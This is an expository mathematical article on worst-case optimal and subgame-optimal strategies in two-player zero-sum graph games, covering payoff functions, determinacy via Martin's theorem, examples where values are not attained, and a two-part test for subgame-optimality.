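# Worst-case optimal strategies after every history in two-player zero-sum graph games

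## What does it mean to play optimally against the worst case after every history?

In a graph game, two players move a token along the edges of a finite directed graph, one edge at a time, forever. The resulting infinite path has a payoff, a number that one player, Max, wants to be high and the other, Min, wants to be low. Other papers call the players Player 1 and Player 2, protagonist and opponent, or Eve and Adam. Whatever Max gains Min loses, so the game is zero-sum. David Gale and F. M. Stewart introduced infinite games of this type in 1953, and computer scientists later used them to model programs that run indefinitely in environments they do not control. *Computer aided synthesis* (Bruyère, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot, which controls a plane's speed but not the weather. Max represents the controller and Min represents everything else, so a good strategy for Max describes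 a controller that works whatever happens.

A strategy for Max is good in the worst case if it guarantees a high payoff no matter what Min does. Much of the theory evaluates the worst case only from the starting position. A stricter standard evaluates it again after every finite sequence of moves, including sequences in which a player has blundered. Whether Max can meet this standard depends on the payoff function, and the answer must be stated carefully because three different claims have nearly the same name.

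### The game and its payoffs

The graph has a finite set of vertices, and every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move. Each vertex belongs to Max or to Min, and its owner chooses the next edge when the token is there. Both players see all past moves, and no moves are simultaneous or random.

A play is an infinite path in the graph, and a history is a finite path that records the moves made so far. A strategy for Max is a function that assigns an outgoing edge to every history ending at one of Max's vertices, including histories that could never occur if Max followed the strategy. For example, a strategy in which Max turns left at the first vertex must still specify what Max does after turning right. A history is compatible with a strategy σ of Max if every move Max makes in it follows σ. Given strategies σ for Max and τ for Min, every history h has exactly one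 continuation in which both players follow their strategies. We write Out(h, σ, τ) for the whole play, including h.

A payoff function assigns a number to every play. It usually computes this number from the weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … of the edges that the token crosses, or from integers, called colours, on the vertices it visits. Bruyère's survey defines all of the following.

| Payoff | Number for a play | Can the first moves matter? |
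|---|---|---|
| Inf | the smallest weight on the play | yes |
| Sup | the largest weight on the play | yes |
| LimInf | the smallest weight that occurs infinitely often | no |
| LimSup | the largest weight that occurs infinitely often | no |
| Mean payoff | the long-run average of the weights | no |
| Discounted sum | w₁ + λw₂ + λ²w₃ + …, for a fixed λ between 0 and 1 | yes |
| Reachability | 1 if the token ever visits a target set, otherwise 0 | yes |
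| Safety | 1 if the token never visits a forbidden set, otherwise 0 | yes |
| Parity | 1 if the greatest colour that occurs infinitely often is even, otherwise 0 | no |

The average of the first n weights of a play does not always converge, so one version of the mean payoff takes the limit inferior of these averages and another takes the limit superior. For example, if the weights come in alternating blocks of ones and zeros, each block twice as long as the one before, the average keeps oscillating between roughly 1/3 and 2/3. The limit inferior is then 1/3 and the limit superior is 2/3. If a play eventually repeats a single cycle forever, both versions equal the average weight of that cycle.

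Reachability, safety and parity are win/lose conditions, where a payoff of 1 means that Max wins. For parity, some writers, such as Brice (2026) in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, let the least colour decide instead of the greatest, but this makes no substantive difference. A game with a numerical payoff becomes a win/lose game, called the threshold game for μ, if we fix a number μ and let Max win when the payoff is at least μ. With Sup, the threshold game is a reachability game, since Max wins exactly when the token crosses an edge of weight at least μ. With Inf, it is a safety game, in which the token must avoid every edge of weight less than μ.

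A payoff function is prefix-independent if removing finitely many moves from the beginning of a play never changes its payoff. These functions have a "no" in the table.

### The value after a history

Fix a history h and a strategy σ for Max. The guarantee of σ after h is the worst payoff that Min can bring about if Max follows σ from then on:

aVal(h, σ) = inf over all strategies τ of Min of payoff(Out(h, σ, τ)).

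The value after h is the best that any strategy guarantees there:

aVal(h) = sup over all strategies σ of Max of aVal(h, σ).

The notation aVal, where "a" stands for "antagonistic", comes from *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* by Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016). They call a strategy σ worst-case optimal at a history h if it achieves the value there, meaning aVal(h, σ) = aVal(h).

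The definition of aVal(h) depends only on what Max can guarantee. Whether Min has a strategy that holds Max down to aVal(h) is a separate question, that of determinacy. Because aVal(h) is a supremum, Max's guarantees may approach it without any of them reaching it, and at such a history Max has no worst-case optimal strategy. Bruyère speaks of a value only where both players have strategies that secure it, so optimal strategies exist by definition. Brice defines the value first and calls a strategy optimal "when it exists". Here the value has to make sense without optimal strategies, because their existence is in doubt.

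The payoff in both formulas is that of the whole play, including h. We can build the history into a new game that starts at the last vertex of h and gives each path ρ from there the payoff that h followed by ρ has in the original game. Brenguier and colleagues call this the residual game and show that its value after a further history h′ equals the value of the original game after h followed by h′. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026), in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, call the same construction a subgame, and Le Roux and Pauly (2016), in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games*, call it a future game.

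How the past affects the residual game depends on the payoff. Suppose the payoff is Inf, and Max owns a vertex v with two continuations, one where every weight is 4 and one where every weight is 1. If the token starts at v, the value is 4 and Max must choose the 4s. After a history whose smallest weight was 3, the value is 3, and Max must still choose the 4s, since the 1s would bring the payoff down to 1. After a history that already contains a 1, the value is 1 and both choices are optimal, because the payoff is 1 either way. With the discounted sum, the past changes the value but not the optimal choice. If h has n moves and their discounted sum is D, a continuation with discounted sum x yields D + λⁿx in total, which increases with x whatever the history.

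A prefix-independent payoff doesn't change when a finite prefix of the play changes, so the value aVal(h) depends only on the last vertex of h. There are therefore at most as many distinct values as vertices, even if the graph has a cycle and so infinitely many histories.

At a vertex of Max, the value equals the largest of the values after the possible next moves, so a move by Max can keep the value or lower it. At a vertex of Min, it equals the smallest of these values, since Max can prepare a separate continuation for each of Min's moves. A move by Min can thus keep the value or raise it. Along a play, the value therefore rises only when Min makes an error and falls only when Max does.

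### A small example

The token starts at a vertex v₀ that belongs to Min. One edge leads to a loop of weight 1. The other leads to a vertex m that belongs to Max, where Max picks between a loop of weight 5 and a loop of weight 2. The payoff is the mean payoff, which equals the weight of the loop where the token ends up.

Max has only two strategies, and each has one guarantee at the start and another after Min has moved to m:

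| Strategy of Max | Guarantee at v₀ | Guarantee after v₀m |
|---|---|---|
| pick 5 | 1 | 5 |
| pick 2 | 1 | 2 |
| the value | 1 | 5 |

Against either strategy, Min's best reply is to take the loop of weight 1 at once. The value at the start is 1, so both strategies are optimal there. If Min mistakenly moves to m, the value rises to 5, and only picking 5 secures it. The strategy that picks 2 is still optimal from the start, even though it needlessly gives up 3 after Min's mistake.

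In *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games*, Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues (2021) ask for more than optimality because a merely optimal strategy may fail to exploit an opponent's poor play. This matters particularly for controllers, since designers plan for the worst case to get a guarantee and seldom because they expect it to happen. In Bruyère's example, the weather does not choose its moves to harm the plane, so "errors by Min" happen on most days, and a controller that is optimal only from the start may do badly on all of them.

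Good play after every history is also required in games where the players' interests are not opposed, but there the purpose is to rule out threats that a player would have no reason to carry out. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues show a small game in which one player plans a move at a vertex that the play never reaches. The move would leave that player worse off than the alternative, but the player never has to make it, because the other player would also suffer from it and so avoids the vertex. Economists call this a non-credible threat, and Reinhard Selten's notion of a subgame-perfect equilibrium rules it out by requiring that the plans remain an equilibrium after every history. In a zero-sum game, a player cannot make such a threat, because a move that is worse for one player is better for the other. If Max picks 2 instead of 5, for example, Min's error increases Min's loss by 1 instead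 of 4.

### Three claims that sound alike

Write v₀ for the starting vertex of any game. "Max can play optimally" may mean one of the following.

- Optimality from the start: some strategy σ satisfies aVal(v₀, σ) = aVal(v₀).
- Optimality history by history: for every history h, some strategy σₕ satisfies aVal(h, σₕ) = aVal(h).
- Subgame-optimality: some strategy σ satisfies aVal(h, σ) = aVal(h) for every history h.

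Subgame-optimality requires a single strategy that is optimal after every history, whereas optimality history by history allows a different strategy for each one. The two are easy to confuse because their definitions differ only in the order of "for every history" and "some strategy".

Subgame-optimality implies optimality history by history, which implies optimality from the start, since the start is itself a history. Optimality from the start does not imply optimality history by history. If we replace the choice between 5 and 2 in the small example with a part of the graph where Max's guarantees approach 5 but never reach it, the value at the start is still 1 and every strategy still attains it, but after Min's error no strategy attains the value. Whether optimality history by history implies subgame-optimality is a subtler question, because if Max consults, after each history h, the strategy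 σₕ that is optimal there, Max may change strategies at every move and never follow any of them through.

The small example satisfies all three claims, because the strategy that picks 5 is optimal at v₀ and after every later history. A claim about a game requires only that some strategy with the property exists. The strategy that picks 2 shows that a strategy can be optimal from the start without being subgame-optimal.

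The literature mostly treats optimality after every history as an assumption. Brenguier and colleagues make it Assumption 1 in their study of admissible strategies, which are those that no other strategy matches against every opponent and beats against some. They report as well known that Inf, Sup, LimInf, LimSup and both versions of the mean payoff satisfy it. A finite graph has finitely many weights, so Inf, Sup, LimInf and LimSup can take only finitely many values, and there is always a best guarantee. The same argument covers every win/lose condition. The mean payoff can take infinitely many values, so it needs a separate proof.

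The term "subgame-optimal" comes from Le Roux and Pauly, and Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2023) also use it in *Sub-game optimal strategies in concurrent games with prefix-independent objectives*. Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues call the same property "subgame perfect". Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan (2018), in *Borel Games with Lower-Semi-Continuous Payoffs*, say "subgame-perfect optimal" and require optimality only after histories at which the player is about to move. This is equivalent to requiring optimality after every history. Suppose that σ is optimal whenever Max is about to move, and consider a history h at which Min is about to move. If the token later reaches one of Max's vertices, σ secures the value there, which is at least the value at h because Min's moves cannot lower it. If Min moves forever, the payoff does not depend on σ.

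Le Roux and Pauly also define a notion between optimality from the start and subgame-optimality, calling a strategy consistent-optimal if it is optimal at every history compatible with it. Such a strategy exploits all of Min's errors but may play suboptimally after an error by Max. In the small example, picking 2 is not even consistent-optimal, since the history v₀m contains no move by Max and is therefore compatible with every strategy. A consistent-optimal strategy need not be subgame-optimal. Suppose Max can also move from m to a new vertex n, where Max chooses between a loop of weight 4 and a loop of weight 0. The strategy that picks 5 at m and 0 at n is consistent-optimal, because following it never brings the token to n. It is not subgame-optimal, because after the history v₀mn the value is 4 but the strategy guarantees only 0.

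A player who follows the same strategy from the first move to the last does not need instructions for positions the strategy avoids. Those instructions matter when a strategy takes over a play that something else began, as when a backup controller replaces a faulty one or a proof joins two strategies at some history. Subgame-optimality covers these cases because it makes no assumption about how the token reached its current position.

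### Strategies with little or no memory

A strategy may depend on the whole history, which grows without bound, so some strategies cannot be carried out with a fixed amount of memory. The two most important restricted classes are positional and finite-memory strategies. A positional strategy depends only on the current vertex, so σ(hv) = σ(v) for every history hv that ends in v. Both strategies in the small example are positional. A finite-memory strategy can be carried out by a finite automaton with a fixed initial state. The automaton updates its state each time the token enters a vertex, and chooses Max's next edge based on its current state and the current vertex. A positional strategy is a finite-memory strategy that needs only one state.

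Suppose Max owns a vertex with two side trips, one to x and back and the other to y and back, and wins if the token visits both x and y infinitely often. Either positional strategy repeats one trip forever and loses. A strategy with two memory states wins by alternating between the trips.

Automata are well suited to strategies that must play well after every history. Le Roux and Pauly observe that a finite-memory strategy remains finite-memory after any history h, because the rest of the strategy uses the same automaton, started in the state that h led to. This also holds for histories the strategy would not have produced, because the automaton reads every vertex of the history, whichever player chose it.

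For prefix-independent payoffs, a positional strategy that is optimal from every vertex is also subgame-optimal, because after a history ending in v it plays as it would from v, and the payoff ignores the history. This can fail for other payoffs. Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues discuss the weak parity condition, under which Max wins if the greatest colour seen at any time is even. Suppose the edges are coloured and Min owns a vertex u with two outgoing edges. One leads to a loop where every colour is 1, so Max loses, and the other has colour 3 and leads to a vertex v owned by Max. From v, Max can enter a loop where every colour is 0 or a loop where every colour is 4. Choosing the 0 loop is optimal from both u and v, but it loses after the history from u to v, when the 4 loop would win.

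The positional strategy that chooses the zeros is optimal from every vertex but not after every history. It wins from v, since the greatest colour is 0. It is also optimal from u, because Min can win there against any strategy. But if Min makes a mistake and moves from u to v, the greatest colour so far is 3, so choosing the zeros now loses, while choosing the fours would win.

The central question is which payoff functions guarantee Max a subgame-optimal strategy in every finite graph, however the vertices are divided between the players. Two related questions are whether determinacy helps to guarantee such a strategy and, if an optimal strategy exists after each history, when a single strategy can be optimal after all of them. If a single strategy suffices, the remaining question is whether it can be positional and, if not, how many states its automaton needs.

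## Does a determined game always have optimal strategies?

A determined game need not have optimal strategies. A game is determined if the supremum of the payoffs Max can guarantee equals the infimum of the upper bounds Min can enforce, and in some determined games no strategy of Max guarantees this common value. Optimal strategies can also exist without determinacy, since in some undetermined games every strategy of Max is optimal from the start.

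To make this exact we need Min's side of the game. Suppose Min commits to a strategy τ. The worst outcome for Min is then the supremum of the payoff over all strategies of Max, and Min wants this supremum to be as small as possible. So the starting vertex v₀ has two numbers:

lower value = sup over σ of inf over τ of payoff(Out(v₀, σ, τ)),

upper value = inf over τ of sup over σ of payoff(Out(v₀, σ, τ)).

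The lower value, aVal(v₀), is the best Max can do when Max must announce a complete strategy and Min then replies. The upper value is the best Min can do when Min must announce first. The lower value never exceeds the upper value, because if one strategy of Max guarantees at least x and one strategy of Min guarantees at most y, the play in which both follow these strategies has a payoff of at least x and at most y, so x ≤ y. The game is determined if the two values are equal.

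In a win/lose game, the lower value is 1 exactly when Max has a winning strategy, and the upper value is 0 exactly when Min has one. The game is therefore determined exactly when one of the players can force a win. Otherwise, its lower value is 0 and its upper value is 1.

### From Zermelo to Martin

Ernst Zermelo's 1913 theorem covers games that always end after a bounded number of moves. If such a game has no draws, one player has a winning strategy, and we can find which one by working backwards from the final positions. A position where Max moves is winning for Max if some move leads to a position that is winning for Max, and a position where Min moves is winning for Max if every move does. This procedure doesn't work for infinite plays, because they have no final position to work backwards from.

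Gale and Stewart got around the difficulty in 1953 for games in which any win by one of the players is decided after finitely many moves. Take a reachability game and suppose that Max has no winning strategy at the start. When Max is about to move, no move can lead to a position from which Max has a winning strategy, because then Max would have had one already. When Min is about to move, at least one move leads to a position from which Max still has no winning strategy, because otherwise Max could prepare a reply to each move and win. If Min always chooses such a move, the token never reaches the target, since at the target Max has already won, and so Min wins. The same argument with the players exchanged covers safety games.

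This is no longer enough for conditions that depend on the whole infinite play. Suppose the payoff is parity, and Min owns a vertex with a loop of colour 2 and an edge to a second vertex, whose only move is a loop of colour 1. Max has no winning strategy, since Min can move to the second vertex. But if Min takes the loop of colour 2 forever, Max wins without having a winning strategy at any point in the play.

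Mathematicians measure the complexity of a winning condition by how it can be built from simple sets of plays. A set of plays is open if every play in it has a finite history whose continuations all belong to the set. Reachability conditions are open. A set is closed if its complement is open, so safety conditions are closed. The Borel sets are the smallest family that contains the open sets, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any countable list of its members. "The token visits x infinitely often" is Borel because it is the intersection of the open conditions "the token visits x at least n times" for every positive integer n. All the payoffs in the first section's table also lead to Borel threshold games.

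Philip Wolfe proved determinacy for the next level of complexity in 1955, and by the early 1970s mathematicians had proved it for the fourth. In 1975 Donald Martin proved that one of the players has a winning strategy whenever the set of plays that Max wins is a Borel set, which covers every level. Martin's theorem applies to games in which the players alternate moves, but a graph game fits this format if the player who does not own the current vertex makes a dummy move.

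The proof replaces the game with a larger one that is decided after finitely many moves, and in which each move also includes information about how the players intend to play later. A winning strategy for the larger game yields one for the original. The larger games involve enormous sets, and Harvey Friedman had shown in 1971 that such sets are unavoidable, since Zermelo's set theory, which lacks the axiom of replacement, cannot prove the theorem. Martin published a shorter proof in 1982. Buffard, Levrel and Mayo (2024), in *Borel Determinacy*, give a streamlined version for a wider audience, and Manthe (2025), in *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean*, turned Martin's 1982 proof into one that a computer checks.

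Martin's theorem puts no limit on the memory a winning strategy may use. *Automata for MSO over Infinite Trees with Quantification over Borel Sets* (2026) contrasts it with a theorem of Yuri Gurevich and Leo Harrington, which guarantees finite-memory winning strategies for a much smaller class of winning conditions.

### The value of a bounded Borel payoff

Martin's theorem is about winning and losing. To get from there to numerical payoffs, we apply it to every threshold game at once.

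Let the payoff f be bounded and Borel, which means that for every number μ the plays with a payoff of at least μ form a Borel set. By Martin's theorem, either Max can force a payoff of at least μ or Min can force a payoff below μ. If Max can force a payoff of at least μ, the same strategy works for every smaller threshold. Max can force every threshold up to the lower bound of f and none above the upper bound. The thresholds that Max can force therefore form an interval that is unbounded below and has a finite right end v.

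For every μ < v, Max can force a payoff of at least μ, so the lower value is at least v. For every μ > v, Min can force a payoff below μ, so the upper value is at most v. The lower value cannot exceed the upper value, so both equal v.

So for every ε > 0, Max has a strategy that guarantees at least v − ε, and Min has one that keeps the payoff below v + ε. Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan state this consequence of Martin's theorem in terms of equilibria. For every ε > 0, such games have an ε-equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Since aVal(v₀) is defined as a supremum of guarantees, some strategy for Max must come within ε of it, so Martin's theorem is needed only for Min's strategy.

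The same holds after every history h, because the residual game has the same bounds and the continuations of h that reach a given threshold also form a Borel set. So aVal(h) equals the upper value after h, and both players have ε-optimal strategies from h.

If f is unbounded, the interval may contain every number or none, but the argument still works with v = ∞ or v = −∞. Games with random moves are different because the players care about the expected payoff, which is not a property of a single play. Martin later proved a determinacy theorem that covers random moves, but Brázdil, Kučera and Novotný point out in *Determinacy in Stochastic Games with Unbounded Payoff Functions* that it does not apply directly to unbounded payoffs. They prove determinacy separately for the total reward collected along a play. They also call a strategy ε-optimal for the value ∞ if it guarantees at least 1/ε,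 a convention that will be useful below.

Nothing in this derivation settles whether v itself belongs to the interval. Max has an optimal strategy exactly if it does.

### Values that no strategy reaches

In the game 𝒜 of Brenguier and colleagues, Max owns every vertex. The token starts at s₁. From there Max can move it to a vertex a and back, as often as Max likes, or to a vertex s₃, where it stays forever. The payoff is the number of visits to a if the token reaches s₃, and 0 otherwise.

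Max can either leave after n visits, for a payoff of n, or never leave, for a payoff of 0. The supremum of these payoffs is ∞, and no strategy reaches it. Min has no decisions to make, so the upper value is also ∞. The game is therefore determined, but Max has no optimal strategy. Brenguier and colleagues use the same game to show that a player may have no undominated strategy.

The game still has no optimal strategy if we squeeze the payoffs into a bounded range without changing their order. Let leaving after n visits pay 1 − 1/(n + 1), so the possible payoffs are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and let never leaving still pay 0. Le Roux and Pauly (2014), in *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games*, present this version as folklore and remark that its payoff function is, in a sense, as close to continuous as a discontinuous function can be. The value is 1, but no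 number of visits gives exactly 1. To come within ε of it, Max needs at least 1/ε − 1 visits, which is 9 visits for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01.

The limit of these ε-optimal strategies as ε shrinks is not optimal. The strategies that leave after 9 visits, after 99, after 999 and so on converge to the strategy that never leaves, which has payoff 0. Max also gets 0 by avoiding every move that lowers the value. Another visit to a keeps the value at 1, while leaving after n visits lowers it to 1 − 1/(n + 1), so Max never leaves.

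Min's moves can remove the problem. Brenguier and colleagues also describe a variant, 𝒢, in which the way to a leads through a vertex of Min, who may send the token straight back to s₁. If Min always does so, Max never reaches a, so the value at the start is 0 and every strategy attains it. After k visits to a, which are possible only if Min has let the token through, the value is k, and Max secures it by leaving at once. Worst-case optimal strategies therefore exist after every history of 𝒢, although the best payoff Max could get with Min's help is still ∞ and still unattainable.

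Such examples exist even when the payoff is prefix-independent, unlike the payoff in 𝒜, which depends on the number of moves from the beginning of the play. Let the graph have two vertices, a and b, both owned by Max, with edges from each vertex to itself and to the other. Max in effect writes an infinite word in the letters a and b. Between any two successive b's there is a run of a's, possibly of length 0. If b occurs infinitely often and the lengths of the runs are bounded, the payoff is 1 − 1/(L + 1), where L is the greatest length that occurs infinitely often. Otherwise the payoff is 0.

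This payoff is prefix-independent, because deleting a finite part of the word changes only finitely many runs. Max gets exactly 1 − 1/(n + 1) by repeating n a's followed by one b, so the value is 1 after every history. But no word pays 1, since a word with a finite L pays less than 1 and a word with no L pays 0. Max therefore has no optimal strategy after any history, whereas in 𝒜 this problem disappears once the token has left.

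Even if a game has the same value after every history, Max may have no optimal strategy, because the payoffs that Max can guarantee may increase through infinitely many values without reaching the value of the game. Bordais and colleagues show that subgame-optimal strategies always exist in turn-based games with a prefix-independent win/lose objective. Optimal strategies can also exist when there are infinitely many possible payoffs, as the mean payoff illustrates.

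*Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) applies Martin's theorem to games with bounded measurable payoffs and explicitly warns that the theorem yields values but not optimal strategies.

### Why the two players cannot both fail

In the bounded version of 𝒜, Max has no optimal strategy, but Min trivially has one. More generally, if the payoff is Borel, at least one player has an optimal strategy. This follows from applying Martin's theorem to the threshold v, the only one that the derivation of the value skipped.

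In the threshold game for v, either Max can force a payoff of at least v or Min can force a payoff strictly below v. In the first case Max has an optimal strategy, and in the second Min does, because optimality only requires Min to keep the payoff from exceeding v. So at least one of the players has an optimal strategy.

We can also ask whether Max can force strictly more than v. If not, Min can hold every play to at most v. Putting the two threshold games together leaves exactly three possibilities:

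- Both players have optimal strategies, and if they use them the payoff is v.
- Only Min has one, and Min can keep every play strictly below v.
- Only Max has one, and Max can keep every play strictly above v.

The mean-payoff example from the first section, with loops of weight 1, 5 and 2, belongs under the first heading, and the bounded version of 𝒜 belongs under the second. An example for the third comes from giving the vertices of 𝒜 to Min and reversing the payoffs, so that leaving after n visits gives a payoff of 1/(n + 1) and never leaving gives 1. Min can make the payoff arbitrarily close to 0 but never equal to 0.

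Payoffs can all be strictly below v without being below it by a fixed margin. In the bounded version of 𝒜, every play has a payoff less than 1, yet Max can get as close to 1 as desired. If Min could keep every payoff below v by a fixed margin, the value would be smaller than v.

This dichotomy applies separately after each history, and the player who lacks an optimal strategy can change from one history to another. Suppose the first move leads either to the bounded version of 𝒜 or to its mirror image, in which Min owns the vertices. Max has no optimal strategy after a move to the bounded version, and Min has none after a move to the mirror image. So neither player has a strategy that is optimal after every history, although after each history one of them has an optimal strategy.

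The argument depends on the absence of chance. When moves are random, Max wants the probability of winning to reach some threshold. Martin's theorem for win/lose games cannot be applied to this goal, because the theorem is about sets of plays and the threshold is a condition on a distribution over plays. *On Strong Determinacy of Countable Stochastic Games* (2017) calls a stochastic game "strongly determined" for a given threshold if, from every state, one player or the other has a winning strategy. *Optimal Strategies in Infinite-state Stochastic Reachability Games* (2011) explains how this property can fail when the threshold equals the game's value v. If each player has only ε-optimal strategies, then whatever strategy one player fixes, the other can win by replying with a strategy closer to optimal, so neither has a winning strategy.

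### Optimal strategies without determinacy

For the converse gap we need an undetermined game, and by Martin's theorem its winning condition cannot be Borel. Using the axiom of choice, we can construct such a game on a very small graph, where Max and Min take turns writing 0 or 1. We have to choose which infinite sequences Max wins.

Each player has as many strategies as there are real numbers. By the axiom of choice, we can arrange both players' strategies in one transfinite list in which every strategy has fewer predecessors than there are real numbers. We go through the list, and for each strategy we pick an unsettled play compatible with it and declare that the opponent wins that play. Such a play always exists, because a strategy leaves all the opponent's choices open and so is compatible with as many plays as there are real numbers, while the earlier steps have settled fewer. At the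 end we choose the winners of the remaining plays arbitrarily. Every strategy now loses at least one play, so neither player can force a win.

Some use of choice is unavoidable here. If one instead adopts the axiom of determinacy, under which every game of this kind is determined, the full axiom of choice is false. The tutorial *Sets, the Axiom of Choice, And All That* (2014) states that the axiom of choice produces an undetermined game, and that if every game is determined, a weak form of choice holds for countable families of sets of real numbers.

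In the undetermined game, every strategy of Max loses against some reply and so guarantees only 0. The value aVal(v₀) is therefore 0, and every strategy of Max is optimal. The same is true for Min, who cannot guarantee anything better than a loss. Le Roux and Pauly conclude from this that optimality is "orthogonal" to determinacy. However, optimality means little here, since even a strategy that gives up immediately is optimal. This also applies only at positions from which Max cannot force a win. If Min blunders into a position where Max has a winning strategy, the value there is 1 and Max needs a winning strategy to play optimally.

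When a payoff takes only finitely many values, as in every win/lose game, there is always a best guarantee, because each guarantee is one of those values. This argument uses neither Borel sets nor Martin's theorem, and it involves Min's strategies only through the definition of a guarantee. With finitely many payoffs, a single strategy can also achieve the best guarantee after every history, but that is a separate result.

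Max has an optimal strategy whenever the set of payoffs contains no infinite strictly increasing sequence, so the finiteness condition is stronger than necessary. If Max's value were not attained, there would be strategies σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, … with guarantees g₁ < g₂ < g₃ < …. For each n, some play compatible with σₙ would have a payoff pₙ below gₙ₊₁, since otherwise σₙ would guarantee gₙ₊₁. But pₙ₊₁ is at least gₙ₊₁, so it is greater than pₙ. The payoffs p₁, p₂, p₃, … would then form an infinite strictly increasing sequence, contradicting the assumption. So if the only possible payoffs are 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, Max always has an optimal strategy, though Min may not. In 𝒜, the set of payoffs contains an infinite strictly increasing sequence, and Max can obtain each payoff in it.

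A rounding argument proves that ε-optimal strategies exist for every bounded payoff, Borel or not. Rounding each payoff down to a multiple of ε leaves only finitely many payoffs, so Max has an optimal strategy for the rounded game. In the original game, that strategy guarantees at least the value minus ε. In their 2014 paper, Le Roux and Pauly apply the same rounding to Borel payoffs, where Martin's theorem supplies Min's strategies as well, and obtain a pair of strategies that is an ε-equilibrium after every history.

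All four combinations of determinacy and attainment occur at the start of a game:

| | Max has an optimal strategy | Max has no optimal strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Determined | the mean-payoff example of the first section | the bounded version of 𝒜 |
| Undetermined | the game built with the axiom of choice | 𝒜 followed by the game built with the axiom of choice |

For the last combination, let Max make n visits to a, as in 𝒜, and then leave for the undetermined game. The payoff is 2 if Max wins that game, 1 − 1/(n + 1) if Max loses it, and 0 if Max never leaves. Max cannot force a win, so leaving after n visits guarantees only 1 − 1/(n + 1). The value is therefore 1, and no strategy attains it. Min cannot force a win either, so against each strategy of Min, Max has a strategy that gets 2, and the upper value is 2.

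### What a strategy of Min can certify

With finitely many payoffs, optimal strategies exist whether or not the game is determined. Determinacy is useful for proving that a strategy is optimal.

Suppose we suspect that a strategy σ, which guarantees g, is optimal for Max. The number g depends only on the plays compatible with σ, but to show that Max cannot do better, we have to rule out every other strategy, and there are usually uncountably many. We can rule them all out at once if Min has a strategy τ such that every play compatible with τ pays at most g. Playing any other strategy σ′ of Max against τ then produces a play that pays at most g, so σ′ guarantees at most g. In the mean-payoff example of the first section, Min's move to the loop of weight 1 certifies that the value is 1, and we don't have to consider what Max might do elsewhere.

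The undetermined game has no such certificate. Its value for Max is 0, but every strategy of Min loses to some strategy of Max. We know that Max cannot force a win only because we went through all of Max's strategies when we constructed the game.

When the payoff is Borel and takes finitely many values, both players have optimal strategies. Le Roux and Pauly's 2014 proof starts from the largest payoff g that Max can guarantee. Max cannot force more than g, because with finitely many payoffs a strategy that always gets more than g would guarantee a larger payoff. By determinacy, Min therefore has a strategy that holds every play to at most g. Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan likewise write the value of a game with finitely many payoffs as both a maximum of minima and a minimum of maxima, rather than with suprema and infima.

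With infinitely many payoffs, one strategy for each player may not be enough to certify the value. In the mirror image of 𝒜, the value is 0 and every strategy of Max is optimal, but no strategy of Min guarantees a payoff of 0. For each n, Min has a strategy that leaves after n visits and gives a payoff of 1/(n + 1), and it takes infinitely many of these strategies to show that Max can guarantee no more than 0.

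Suppose a designer's controller plays the role of Max, and no controller can guarantee the required payoff of at least μ. If the threshold game is determined, a single behaviour of the environment defeats every controller, and the designer can study it to see why the requirement is too strong. If the threshold game were undetermined, each controller would still fail in some environment, but it might take different environments to defeat different controllers.

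## How can one check that a strategy stays optimal, and when is continuity enough?

A strategy is subgame-optimal if it attains the value after every history. We can't check this one history at a time, because there are infinitely many histories and the guarantee after each is an infimum over all of Min's strategies. We can instead check two conditions, one on single moves and one on whole plays. Both depend on how the value changes from one history to the next.

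### The one-step rule

Let hu be the history h followed by a move to the vertex u. By the rule from the first section, aVal(h) is the largest of the values aVal(hu) if h ends at a vertex of Max and the smallest if it ends at a vertex of Min.

If h ends at a vertex of Max, then aVal(h) is the largest value aVal(hu) over the successors u. A strategy σ that moves from h to u has the same guarantee before and after the move, so aVal(h, σ) = aVal(hu, σ) ≤ aVal(hu). Hence no strategy guarantees more than the largest successor value. Conversely, let u be a successor with the largest value, and let ε > 0. Some strategy guarantees at least aVal(hu) − ε after hu, and Max can use it after h by first moving to u. Since ε is arbitrary, aVal(h) ≥ aVal(hu).

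If h ends at a vertex of Min, Min can move to any successor u, so the guarantee of σ after h is the smallest aVal(hu, σ), which is at most the smallest successor value aVal(hu). Conversely, Max can pick for each u a strategy σᵤ that guarantees at least aVal(hu) − ε after hu, and then follow the σᵤ that matches Min's move. This combined strategy guarantees the smallest successor value minus ε.

Max can combine the strategies freely because no history begins with both hu and hu′ when u ≠ u′, so the plans for different moves of Min never conflict. Max must see Min's move, because otherwise a single plan would have to work after every possible move.

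The proof does not need determinacy, because it never uses a strategy of Min that limits Max's payoff. *Subgame Maxmin Strategies in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Tolerance Levels* (Flesch, Herings and colleagues, 2021) allows payoffs so general that the standard axioms of set theory do not prove that the lower and upper values agree. It states all its results for the lower value, which is our aVal, and this does not weaken them.

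The proof uses the finiteness of the graph. Max has finitely many moves at each vertex, so one of them always reaches the largest successor value and keeps the value. If a vertex of Max had infinitely many exits with payoffs 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, its value would be 1, but every move would lead to a smaller value.

### A test in two parts

Suppose the payoff is bounded. Then a strategy σ of Max is subgame-optimal exactly when both of the following hold:

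1. σ never lowers the value, so aVal(hσ(h)) = aVal(h) for every history h that ends at a vertex of Max.
2. Every play that follows σ from some history onwards has a payoff of at least the limit of the values along the play.

The limit in part 2 exists whenever part 1 holds, because once Max starts to follow σ, no move by either player lowers the value, and a bounded sequence that never falls converges. Flesch and colleagues prove the test for stochastic games, where they need tools from probability theory, but the proof is short for games without chance.

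Suppose σ passes both parts, and take any play that follows σ from h onwards. After h the values start at aVal(h) and never fall, so their limit is at least aVal(h). By part 2, the payoff is also at least aVal(h). This holds whatever Min does, so σ guarantees aVal(h) after h.

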